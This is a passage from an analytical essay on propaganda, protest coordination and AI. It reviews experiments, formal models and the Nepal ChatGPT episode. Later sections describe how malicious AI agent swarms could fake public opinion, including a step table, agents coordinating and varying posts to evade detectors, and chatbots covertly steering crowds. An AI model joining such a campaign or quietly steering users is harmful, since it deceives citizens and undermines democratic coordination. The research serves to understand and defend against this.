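Propaganda can also deter people who are neither convinced nor intimidated, if they think it has worked on everyone else. Huang and Cruz (2022) tested this with 895 Chinese internet users in the summer of 2018. Four groups each saw a different piece of state media: a slick one-minute video about China's progress, or an article about its space program, its claim to be the world's largest democracy, or the worldwide popularity of Xi's book. A fifth group saw nothing. Participants gave their own views, then guessed how an average person who had seen the same material would answer.

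After adjusting for background differences, the messages raised people's own support for the regime by 3.9 percentage points and their estimate of other people's support by 9.2. The messages had no clear effect on how stable people thought the regime was, but they raised people's estimate of how stable others would think it was by 6.7 points. People also expected others to be less willing to protest, which is the kind of belief that was enough to keep people at home in the hill town.

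Participants' own willingness to protest didn't change overall. Huang and Cruz argue that two effects canceled out: expecting others to be less willing to protest made people less willing themselves, while the articles about space and Xi's book directly made them more willing, perhaps because praise of China's greatness made local injustice more annoying. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main results, because Huang and Cruz randomized the messages but not people's beliefs about each other, and they asked about participants' own willingness first. Reassuringly, they found no such effect when they reversed the analysis to test whether people's own willingness influenced their guesses about others.

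People's own estimates of the regime's stability barely changed, which doesn't fit the simple signaling account very well. Some of the messages were fairly soft, so this isn't a clean test, but it does suggest that the audience for a display of strength may be partly imaginary.

*Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) presents a formal model in which a few citizens believe government propaganda, and the rest know better but want to act as others do. As a result, most of the population behaves as if it believed the propaganda. Governments in the model also tend to choose a lot of propaganda just when it is ineffective, so heavy spending on propaganda is poor evidence that it works.

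### Other countries and times of crisis

Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro was a hard case for the theory, because a government in permanent crisis might not be able to look strong. Lutscher and Donnay (2025), in *A difficult test for hard propaganda*, showed Venezuelans propaganda images alongside more neutral government communication. People saw the propaganda as stronger, even if they thought the government was weak. They became less willing to join protests but, oddly, more motivated to challenge the regime. In the formula, that would be a rise in B or D and a larger rise in C.

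*The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda* (Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, 2026) compares this with experiments in Turkey and the United States. Among government opponents, hard propaganda reduced stated willingness to protest by six to seven percentage points in Venezuela in 2020 and in Turkey in late 2022, close to Huang's 0.069. The effect disappeared in Turkey in spring 2023, during a fierce presidential campaign.

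The Turkish opponents watched either a three-minute government video about national unity against enemies or a nature slideshow. The video made them more anxious and angrier in both periods. Anxiety tends to keep people at home and anger tends to get them out, so the same video could deter or provoke them depending on which emotion is stronger. The deterrent effect in 2022 may only reflect caution in answering, since about half of the opponents who saw the video that year thought the government was running the survey, compared with 16% of those who saw the slideshow. But caution is a less convincing explanation because the share of video viewers who suspected the government rose to 61% in 2023, when the deterrent effect had gone.

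Hard propaganda backfired among President Trump's opponents in a US survey. In *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?*, Lutscher and Donnay surveyed 1,019 adults in June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, and showed them pairs of official photographs of Trump: at his desk, walking with senior officials and a general, or addressing police. His opponents thought he looked stronger with the police than at his desk. They were also more willing to protest, by 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale after seeing him with the police and by 0.08 after seeing him with the officials.

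A display of propaganda can make a government look strong without deterring protest. Americans have a legal right to protest and mostly expect to get home safely, so making the president look stronger doesn't make protesting seem much more dangerous, and the anger remains. The effect of propaganda seems to depend on whether people believe the government will use its strength against them.

Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, studied propaganda about China's reversal of its COVID policy in December 2022. They gave 3,314 people real news-agency excerpts and asked whether they would protest against a seven-day local lockdown. A hard message ordering reopening had no clear deterrent effect. It made people think the state would see such a protest as more rightful, since protesters would be resisting local officials who lagged behind Beijing. But when people first read a hard message demanding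 loyalty to "Zero-COVID" and then the one ordering reopening, their willingness to protest fell by 0.230 on a seven-point scale, or about 0.04 on Huang's scale.

Yang and Zhu suggest that the contradiction itself made the regime look powerful, because only a dominant regime can reverse itself so bluntly. This is very close to Wedeen's account of Syria. But by a rough calculation, the two hard conditions differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so the difference may be due to chance.

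### Propaganda that persuades

Henderson's *The True Purpose of Propaganda* draws on Huang's work to argue that propaganda is meant to frighten people, not to brainwash them. That claim is too general. Huang's argument is limited to hard propaganda, and there is good evidence that *soft propaganda*, which is subtler and sleeker (for example, a credible-looking news story or an entertaining film), can change beliefs.

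The strongest evidence that propaganda can persuade comes from schools. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high school curriculum, with provinces starting in different years. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and used the staggered start to separate the new textbooks' effect from differences between provinces and age groups. They estimated a persuasion rate of about 20%, meaning the textbooks won over roughly one in five of the students who would not otherwise have held the intended view.

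Two things may reconcile this with Huang's bored students, who learned the content and were no happier with the government. First, Huang compared students who remembered more with students who remembered less from the same courses, which would miss the effect if the courses had shifted everyone's views a little. Second, university lectures may come too late, after school has already had most of the effect on students' views.

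Mattingly and Yao (2022) found that nationalist video clips made Chinese viewers angrier and changed their attitudes toward foreign countries. The clips did persuade people, but hostility to Japan isn't the same as approval of the Chinese government. In the COVID experiment, both soft and hard messages in favor of reopening made people more likely to say they preferred reopening. Yang and Zhu suspect that some of them already preferred it and now felt free to say so. Soft propaganda, unlike hard propaganda, also lowered people's ratings of the government's handling of the pandemic when they read expert arguments for lockdowns and then expert arguments for reopening.

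*Propaganda in Autocracies* (Carter and Carter, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It reports that, across many autocracies, the constraints on a ruler shape the propaganda. Rulers who have to worry about elections need people to believe at least some of it, while rulers without such constraints can use absurd propaganda. If this is right, absurd propaganda does tend to come from governments with less to fear from the public, and citizens who read it as a sign of dominance are reasoning well.

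Governments also use both hard and soft propaganda. Zhang and Liu (2025) write in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* that China has been putting political narratives into films, songs and games, but that little is known about whether the new style even attracts more viewers. Some hard propaganda may not be strategic. Huang suggests that junior officials may produce crude slogans because that is what they know how to make.

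### What AI makes cheaper

*Xinwen Lianbo*, China's state evening news program, is impressive mainly because it shows viewers that the state controls the channels, keeps rivals off the air and can ignore jokes about the program. Its dull scripts cost little to write even without AI. AI makes text, images and video much cheaper to produce, but a language model doesn't give a weak government any of these powers.

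Hard propaganda also reduces goodwill toward a government, as Huang's experiment showed, and that loss hurts a weak government more. Suppose the weak government's original cost of 5 included only 0.8 for production, and AI makes production free. Its cost is then 4.2, still more than the 4 that a quiet population is worth, so it keeps silent and propaganda still signals strength. The fall to costs of 0.5 and 1 is therefore realistic only for displays that are almost entirely content, such as a flood of patriotic videos from accounts anyone could have opened.

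Those displays should become weaker signals as people learn how cheap they are. That could take years, and until then a weak government, or a movement with a dozen members, could look much more powerful than it is. Crude propaganda on state television might even become more informative. Once any ministry can order a polished film for very little money, people can no longer blame a clumsy one on a lack of talent, and may conclude that the government doesn't care what they think.

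AI also lets governments switch cheaply from hard to soft propaganda, which may matter more than its effects on signaling. Junior officials who could only write slogans can now produce watchable videos. Getting people to watch them is still difficult for governments that are used to state television and newspapers and now compete with everything else on a phone.

Cheaper surveillance improves enforcement, so it can make a weak government strong instead of just making it look strong. It can also reduce how persuasive propaganda needs to be. *Propaganda and Repression* (Gitmez and Sonin, 2024) models a ruler who wants as few open opponents as possible. At any level of punishment, some citizen is on the verge of opposing the ruler. Harsher punishment deters that citizen, so propaganda no longer has to persuade people who are already too afraid to oppose the ruler. If AI helps the police find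 dissidents, a government can get the same obedience with less convincing messages.

A government could also display its AI directly, by boasting that its systems read every private message or recognize every face in a crowd. Boasting requires no resources, so a weak government can do it too. Arresting someone within an hour of a private message is harder to fake, though the police could have used an informer and credited the AI. None of the experiments above tested this kind of display. It might deter people more than a poem about Xi does, because it directly concerns their chance of being caught. But people can also check the claim. If 3,000 people march past the cameras and none are arrested afterwards, they learn that the government was bluffing.

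## Common knowledge and the problem of acting together

Suppose an anonymous leaflet reaches every home in the hill town, saying correctly that 3,000 residents want the regional government gone. A discontented resident who believes it still doesn't know whether her neighbors read theirs, and they don't know whether she read hers. But if somebody reads the same words over a loudspeaker in the market at noon, they become common knowledge among the people there, because everyone hears them and sees everyone else hearing them.

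In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used this difference to explain why societies put so much effort into public ceremonies. People at a coronation may learn little about the king, but they learn that everyone else has seen the crowd. Chwe also applied the idea to advertising. Few people want a new kind of computer that nobody else uses, so its maker has a reason to pay extra for an ad during the Super Bowl, when viewers know that much of the country is watching. Chwe found that companies selling products people use socially, such as beer, did pay more per viewer to advertise on popular American shows.

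Common knowledge, taken literally, requires infinitely many levels of knowing what others know. *Community by Design* (2025) calls this absurdly stringent and follows game theorists in using an approximation that only requires people to be fairly confident at each level. An event that many people watch together can give them that confidence.

### Hidden opinions and thresholds

A population can look loyal until shortly before it revolts. The economist Timur Kuran attributed this to *preference falsification*, which means expressing a preference in public that you don't hold, because of pressure from others. Each person who pretends to support the government makes the opposition look smaller, which makes it riskier for the next person to speak. Once a few people do speak, the opposition looks larger, and it can become safer for others to join them. *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran's paper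 on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, uses this to explain why they surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. In a poll of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% said the revolution had totally surprised them, and only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected it.

Better information about the government may not solve this problem. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) presents a formal model of speaking openly in which silence and dissent can both be stable, even if everyone observes the political situation perfectly. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr's model of rebellion has a similar result.

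Kuran's account relies on the idea of a threshold, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. In the earlier formula, it is the smallest n at which p(n)B − C(n) + D is positive.

A crowd of 100 people might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first person would still throw a stone, but nobody would join because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. The average threshold would have risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter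 pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the rioters as radicals and the quiet crowd as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general rule that everyone joins only if, for every number of participants L below the full group size, more than L people have thresholds of L or lower. The altered crowd fails at L = 1 because only one person has a threshold that low. In a crowd of 100 people who all have thresholds of 1, people are far more willing to join on average, but nobody will act first.

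If real crowds were this fragile, opinion polls would say almost nothing about whether a protest will happen. But Macy and Evtushenko noticed that the example requires people to apply their thresholds with perfect precision. They gave each person with threshold T a probability of acting instead:

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

With a larger m, people stick to their thresholds more strictly. At m = 0.2, they deviate only about 3% of the time on average, but much more often when L is close to T. Once one person in the altered crowd has acted, each of the two people with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of joining anyway, so the chance that at least one does is 70%. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability. It could also start a protest in a group with nobody at threshold 0, and both effects were greater in larger groups. Someone who tries to start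 or stop a protest by adding or removing one first mover, perhaps with a fake account, may therefore have less influence than Granovetter's example suggests.

### When everyone has to guess

People in a threshold model can see how many others have already acted. In a *global game*, they decide at the same time, each with slightly different information about how strong the government is. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed this approach to explain speculative attacks on currencies, and others have since applied it to revolutions.

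Let θ be the share of the population that has to turn out to bring down the government. Joining costs t, and a successful uprising is worth 1 to each person who joined. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there are again two equilibria: everybody joins, or nobody does. Now suppose that each person has only a private estimate of θ, with a very small error. Only one equilibrium is left, and in it the government falls if

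θ < 1 − t

To see why, take a person whose estimate puts them on the border between joining and staying home. They can't tell whether other people's estimates are mostly higher or lower than theirs, so to them every turnout from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance that turnout exceeds θ is then 1 − θ, and joining is worthwhile if that chance is greater than t. With t = 0.7, people bring down a government that 25% of them could topple. If it would take 50%, they all stay home because they are unsure what the others will do, even though almost everyone's estimate of θ is nearly perfect and they would win easily if they all came.

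A sufficiently precise public signal brings back both equilibria. People can use it to act together, but they can also use it to coordinate on staying home, for example after a convincing public display of the government's strength.

Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) adds a government that can secretly make itself look stronger. Citizens know it may be exaggerating, but they can't fully correct for this because a government that looks strong may be a weaker one that exaggerates a lot. Edmond found that if the number of information sources stays the same and each becomes precise enough, the government becomes harder to overthrow. Adding sources makes it easier to overthrow because the government has more to manipulate, unless controlling many sources takes little more effort than controlling a few. AI could create that exception. A system that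 writes slanted posts for ten channels can write them for ten thousand, and if people get their news from two or three chatbots, a government may only have to pressure two or three companies.

Giving people the same information can also reduce protest. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) describes a companion result on protests whose benefits go to everyone, including people who stay home. More similar information helps people act together when the regime is hard to topple, but worsens free-riding when the regime is easy to topple. This could partly explain why Hong Kong students were less likely to march after learning that more of their classmates would.

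### Soap operas in Mexico and Rwanda

Research on media often overlooks what people believe about others. The framework for studying the social effects of entertainment in *Mass Media and Social Change* (La Ferrara, 2015) lists three ways that programs affect people: informing them, giving them role models or changing their preferences, and taking up their time. A broadcast also lets listeners know what other people have heard, but researchers can't easily isolate this effect because broadcasts are normally public.

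*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias, 2019) got around the problem with an experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. With UNESCO, Arias arranged a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who becomes violent. The town hall played it over a loudspeaker, but hills kept part of the town from hearing it clearly. In the area that could hear the loudspeaker, Arias invited randomly chosen households to listen together in a cafeteria. In the rest of the town, randomly chosen households got the program on a CD from staff who hinted that nobody else had it. Interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households over the next few days.

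The CD had no detectable effect. People invited to the cafeteria differed from those given the CD in several ways:

| Outcome | Cafeteria invitation compared with CD |
|---|---|
| Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | 0.65 standard deviations higher |
| Would raise children to share housework equally | 16 percentage points more likely |
| Would intervene or call the police if a neighbor beat his wife | 20 percentage points more likely |
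| Signed a petition for a women's support group | 20 percentage points more likely |
| Expectation that the next generation of men will be less violent | 0.42 standard deviations lower |

The greater pessimism surprised Arias, who suggested that the broadcast might also have made people more aware of how common violence was.

Households that could hear the loudspeaker but were not invited also thought the community was more opposed to violence, by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with people who had neither the broadcast nor the CD. But they were only one to six percentage points more likely to sign the petition, a difference that could easily be chance. Hearing a public message may therefore change people's beliefs about others without changing what they do. The cafeteria made it more obvious that others were listening, but only about a quarter of the invited households went, and some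 of them may have discussed the program afterwards.

The study was small, and who could hear the loudspeaker depended on the hills rather than random assignment. The CD estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Arias also measured "personal beliefs" by asking whether violence against women happens in the town, not whether it is wrong. People may also have said what they thought their neighbors wanted to hear, though such conformity is part of what a study of norms is meant to measure.

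The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had earlier studied norms separately from personal beliefs in Rwanda. In a yearlong experiment published in 2009, some communities listened to a radio drama about reconciliation between two fictional villages in conflict, while others listened to a drama about health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed what they saw as normal in their society, including intermarriage and open disagreement. It also changed how they behaved when each group received a stereo and tapes to share at the end. The health groups tended to leave them with a local official, while the reconciliation groups argued more about what to do and were more inclined to manage them together. All the communities listened in groups, so the experiment didn't test whether private listening would have worked as well.

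The radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) encouraged the killing of Tutsi during the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that had good reception with villages where hills blocked the signal, using later prosecutions to measure participation in the violence. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the station. Militia violence also rose in neighboring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Persuasion of listeners can't fully explain the indirect effect, because it includes people the broadcasts didn't reach. The effect is consistent with people joining because others had joined, but militias could also have recruited in neighboring villages by ordinary means.

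The political scientist Scott Straus had argued in 2007 that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide. He examined where and when people could hear the station and interviewed convicted perpetrators, who mostly said other men had recruited them face to face. Gordon Danning (2018) used qualitative evidence to challenge Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, because it relies on where a signal was available and not on who listened. Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than it seems, because even under Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate 90% of the participation had other causes, and radio could have emboldened the men who did the recruiting. But the 10% figure is uncertain, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from common knowledge, since RTLM also spread hatred and told killers where to find people.

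### Private conversations with AI

A conversation with a chatbot is a lot like the CD. Suppose a chatbot privately tells each of the hill town's 3,000 discontented residents that most of their neighbors agree with them. Even if they all believe it, none of them knows that the others have heard it too.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses global games to argue that personalized media protect the existing order. If everyone sees a different feed, no public signal shows how discontented people are, so discontent can become widespread without becoming common knowledge. This requires no censor, because people choose the feeds that suit them. Private messages don't fully solve the problem. If Ana writes to Ben that she will march, she can't be sure he read it. If he confirms, he can't be sure she saw the confirmation, and so on. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*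 (2026) uses a simulation to suggest that online settings are especially likely to fragment the shared understanding that large groups need in order to coordinate.

The argument from global games is weaker than it looks. In the model, when t is 0.2, people with only private information still topple any government that 80% of them could bring down, so losing public signals protects governments mainly when protesters have a lot to lose. People with personalized feeds also still see election results, food prices, crowds in the street, and posts with millions of views. In Russia, VK increased protest, probably because its protest communities let members see how many others had joined. A chatbot doesn't show users this, so people could find it harder to coordinate if they replace time in group chats with private conversations with AI, but this effect has not been established.

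Someone trying to organize a group may also do better by communicating publicly. *Going Public* (2026) models a person who runs a test and reports the result to a group making a collective decision. In the model, this person can achieve with public messages anything they could achieve with private ones, so telling each member something different gives no advantage, while telling them all the same thing can make the message more credible. Even a campaigner whose chatbot tailors its arguments perfectly might therefore want to address the group publicly.

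An AI service could use private conversations to collect pledges from people willing to march if 1,000 others do, and publicly announce the march once it had enough. Nobody would have to go first, but users would have to trust the service not to give their names to the police.

### AI as a shared point of reference

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating if one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. For example, two people who have lost each other might both think to look by the clock at the railway station. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes generative AI as a new "coordinating substrate" for culture. If most people in the hill town consult the same chatbot, and know that the others do, whichever square it suggests could become a focal point.

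People can use a chatbot's answers to coordinate only if they expect it to give everyone the same answer. Chatbots often respond differently when a question is reworded, and a chatbot that remembers its users may tailor its suggestions to them. Posting an answer publicly removes this doubt because everyone can then see the same one.

Identical answers can also make people act alike without any common knowledge. If a chatbot separately tells 3,000 people to be in the market square at noon, and each simply does as it suggests, they will all meet there. In other situations, acting alike would be a disadvantage. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) points out that many agents running on one model may interpret a shared message in the same way, which links decisions that would otherwise be separate. Protesters who ask the same AI for the best way out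 of a square might all end up in one narrow street.

Some evidence suggests that groups respond to a visible recommendation. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) places an AI persuader in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which telling players what would have been best for the group changed what they did next.

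The clearest political example comes from Nepal, where young protesters forced out Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli in September 2025 after a social media ban and a deadly police crackdown. They then had to agree on someone to lead an interim government. According to an interview in BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, the army chief asked for a representative, but the protest had no leader. Most of the protesters might have accepted any of several candidates, but they had to choose the same one.

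Members of Youths Against Corruption, a server on the chat platform Discord, asked ChatGPT who should lead Nepal. Charter 97 (2025), summarizing a report in *The Times*, writes that ChatGPT suggested an engineer, a former education minister, the rapper and Kathmandu mayor Balen Shah, and the former chief justice Sushila Karki. When users asked it to pick one, its answers leaned toward Karki. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* reports that more than 100,000 people joined the server and that local media broadcast its debates and open votes. Karki won the vote, and by September 12 the president had appointed her prime minister.

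Charter 97 also writes that the protesters delegated the choice to AI, which goes too far. Karki might well have won without ChatGPT. Her supporters cited her record of taking on corrupt officials, according to OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power* (2025). ChatGPT seems to have mostly named people who were already prominent. Shah beat Oli by almost 50,000 votes in Oli's own constituency in March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The live discussions and the broadcast vote probably did more than ChatGPT to make support for Karki common knowledge, because they let people see how many others backed her. The vote was still a rough measure of Nepali opinion, since Discord users might not be Nepali or might have several accounts.

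A chatbot would probably have more influence over a choice where no option already stands out, such as which of four similar squares to meet in. Its maker, or a government able to pressure its maker, could then choose where the crowd gathers. Either could also send a quarter of the users to each square, so that 3,000 people who expected to stand together would end up in groups of 750. The users could prevent this split by comparing their answers in public before they set out.

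## Faking public opinion

Anyone with twenty accounts could have made a candidate look more popular in Nepal's Discord vote. That would have been a small case of synthetic consensus, the false appearance of wide agreement. Citizens use signs of public opinion to decide whether to speak up or turn out, and officials use them to decide which policies are safe to adopt. The two groups look for these signs in different places, so fooling both requires different methods.

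### What citizens believe about each other

In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others don't. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes a clear case in Saudi Arabia. Most of the roughly 500 married men recruited in Riyadh thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most also underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure, without trying to convince them that women should work. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest, and months later their wives were more likely to have interviewed for a job. A false figure could presumably have had the opposite effect.

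The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that silence can make people misjudge public opinion. In her *spiral of silence*, people who fear isolation go quiet when they feel outnumbered. As with Kuran's preference falsification, their silence makes their side look even smaller, which silences more of them.

Faking public opinion takes few accounts because most people never post. Suppose an online group has 10,000 members, and 100 of them comment on a plan to close the local library, 60 against it and 40 in favor. Fifty fake accounts in favor would turn a 60–40 majority against closure into a 90–60 majority for it, although they make up only 0.5% of the group. If 20 of the opponents then stop commenting, the real comments will be evenly split even after the faker deletes the fake accounts.

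The spiral of silence is weaker in practice than the theory suggests. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.10 between thinking that others share your opinion and being willing to express it. But much of this research comes from countries where voicing an unpopular opinion risks little more than social discomfort, and the effect could be larger where it risks prison. *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (2022), by Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl, tested fake comments that posed as the views of ordinary citizens and found some evidence that they change people's perception of public opinion.

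### How an AI swarm would work

Someone who can run fifty accounts with AI can probably run fifty thousand. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The definition also requires that the agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Older botnets mostly repeated the same text on a schedule, which made them easier to spot.

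Some parts of this already exist. The public radio station WEKU (2025) carried a report on a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write comments for TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. The operation often wrote both a post and the replies to it, apparently to make the post look like it had drawn real interest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes batches of comments from a Russian-linked source that appeared on accounts that seemed to be based in different parts of the world. The table lists the steps of a swarm campaign.

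| Step | Documented | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts | States have run networks of fake accounts with human staff | One operator runs thousands of AI personas that remember their past conversations |
| Joining communities | Human operators have posed as locals | Agents map a social network, pick receptive groups and copy their slang |
| Posting | AI has written posts, replies to them, and comments for seemingly unrelated accounts | Agents vary their style and timing enough to evade detectors |
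| Adapting | Campaigners compare versions of a message | Agents test millions of versions and spread the best ones without human help |
| Faking a majority | People often conform to their peers | Apparent agreement across political camps changes opinions and norms over the long term |
| Feeding other AI systems | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them | Future chatbots repeat the stories as fact |

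Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. Swarms would do best on platforms that reward attention regardless of where a post came from. People might respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on established news outlets. If users began to leave, platforms would have a reason to act, though they would probably do only enough to keep them.

The least certain step is the fake majority's influence on real people. Schroeder and colleagues note that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but think AI removes some of the limits on human-run campaigns. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, agrees that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion.

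### Experiments with people

Agreement is good evidence only when people reach their views separately. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and all three say yes. If they make their mistakes independently, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the chance that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If the three advisers are really one adviser with three names, the figure is still 0.70. A swarm tries to get the trust that people would reasonably give to independent voices.

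People respond to agreement even when they know it comes from AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted things such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five systems they knew were AI. Three advisers improved their accuracy compared with one, but five didn't improve it further. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Giving the AIs a more human manner did not increase conformity on average, which suggests a swarm may not need to pass as human to have some effect.

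In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people from the UK and US into group chats with three AI agents. The paper doesn't state explicitly whether participants were told that the agents were AI. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. The third began the same way, but the two supporting agents switched sides partway through, one after the other. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

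But some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted suspected a coordinated effort and became more certain of their original view. People who faced three opponents also read more opposing arguments than people who faced one, so the agents' agreement with each other may not alone explain the larger changes in opinion. The experiment measured participants' own opinions, not what they thought the public believed, so it is better evidence about persuasion than about pluralistic ignorance.

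In these two experiments, the AIs advised people or argued with them. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the AIs were instead ordinary members of a group. In each round, the 24 members paired up at random, and each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They earned more when their sentence resembled their partner's. After 40 rounds, groups tended to settle on a common description. The 127 human participants knew that a partner might be an AI, but not which partners were.

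A group of 24 that included 3 AI agents agreed slightly more than an all-human group did. Groups with 8 or 12 agents agreed less. The group with 18 agreed strongly again, but on the agents' kind of description, listing triangles and squares where human-led groups described something like a sitting rabbit. The agents started out with similar wording and changed it less than the humans did. People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it.

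These agents had no instructions to influence anyone, so a group can drift toward AI members' habits without any manipulation. But the result may not apply to politics, which people care about more than what a shape is called. Each proportion of agents appears to have been tested in only one group under the main setup, and the group with 18 agents had just six humans, so the exact proportions at which agents help, disrupt or take over are very uncertain.

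A field experiment on Reddit gives some reason to doubt that simple bots have much influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,442 posts and comments on non-political forums. They gave most of the writers an award with a short message, either from an account that announced it was a bot or from one that looked human. Users had no way to know that researchers ran the human-looking account. Neither kind of award made people post more. Users who got an award from the bot because they had "won a lottery" posted less than users who got nothing, but the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made, so this result may be due to chance. People replied to the human-looking account more often than to the bot.

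A single award does not imitate a majority, but in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor came closer by secretly giving randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake upvote as soon as they appeared. These comments ended up rated about 25% higher on average, while fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. Small fakes may therefore work when they look like other people's judgments, especially favorable ones.

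### Simulations

Simulations can include thousands of accounts, but their results depend on assumptions about how people behave. Björn Ross and colleagues (2019) simulated the spiral of silence in a divided network and found that bots making up 2–4% of the accounts could make their opinion dominant in about two-thirds of cases. Their model assumes that people fall silent when they feel outnumbered. If real people respond as weakly as the 66 studies suggest, bots would probably need to make up a larger share of the accounts.

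*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can organize a campaign by themselves. It simulated a social network of 50 agents, with no human participants, in which 10 agents tried to promote a candidate and a hashtag. When the campaign agents knew only their goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. This rose to 96% when they also knew who their teammates were, and letting them discuss strategy and vote on it added little more. Simulated users re-shared a campaign post 0.75 times on average when the campaign agents knew only their goal, 1.02 times when they also knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they also discussed strategy.

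The operator of a swarm may therefore need to do little more than give the agents a goal and a list of teammates. But these agents would have been easy to notice. Their posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary simulated users. Someone could instruct agents to vary their posts more, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, but these agents didn't do so on their own.

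*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation. In its main runs, 1,000 AI operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians. Compared with runs without operators, they raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points on a ten-point scale, raised support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. Olejnik and colleagues say these numbers don't estimate effects on real people.

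The simulation also leaves out the main way a fake majority is supposed to work. When a civilian sees a post, a formula multiplies several factors, including how persuasive an AI judge finds the post, how much the civilian trusts its source, and how often the civilian has seen it before. The formula doesn't include how many other accounts seem to agree. The simulation is useful for tracing how a campaign's posts reach people, but its belief changes come from persuasion by many separate posts.

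### Russian and Iranian campaigns in 2026

Real campaigns have so far had more success with fake authorities than with fake crowds. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, but these got few views, likes or replies.

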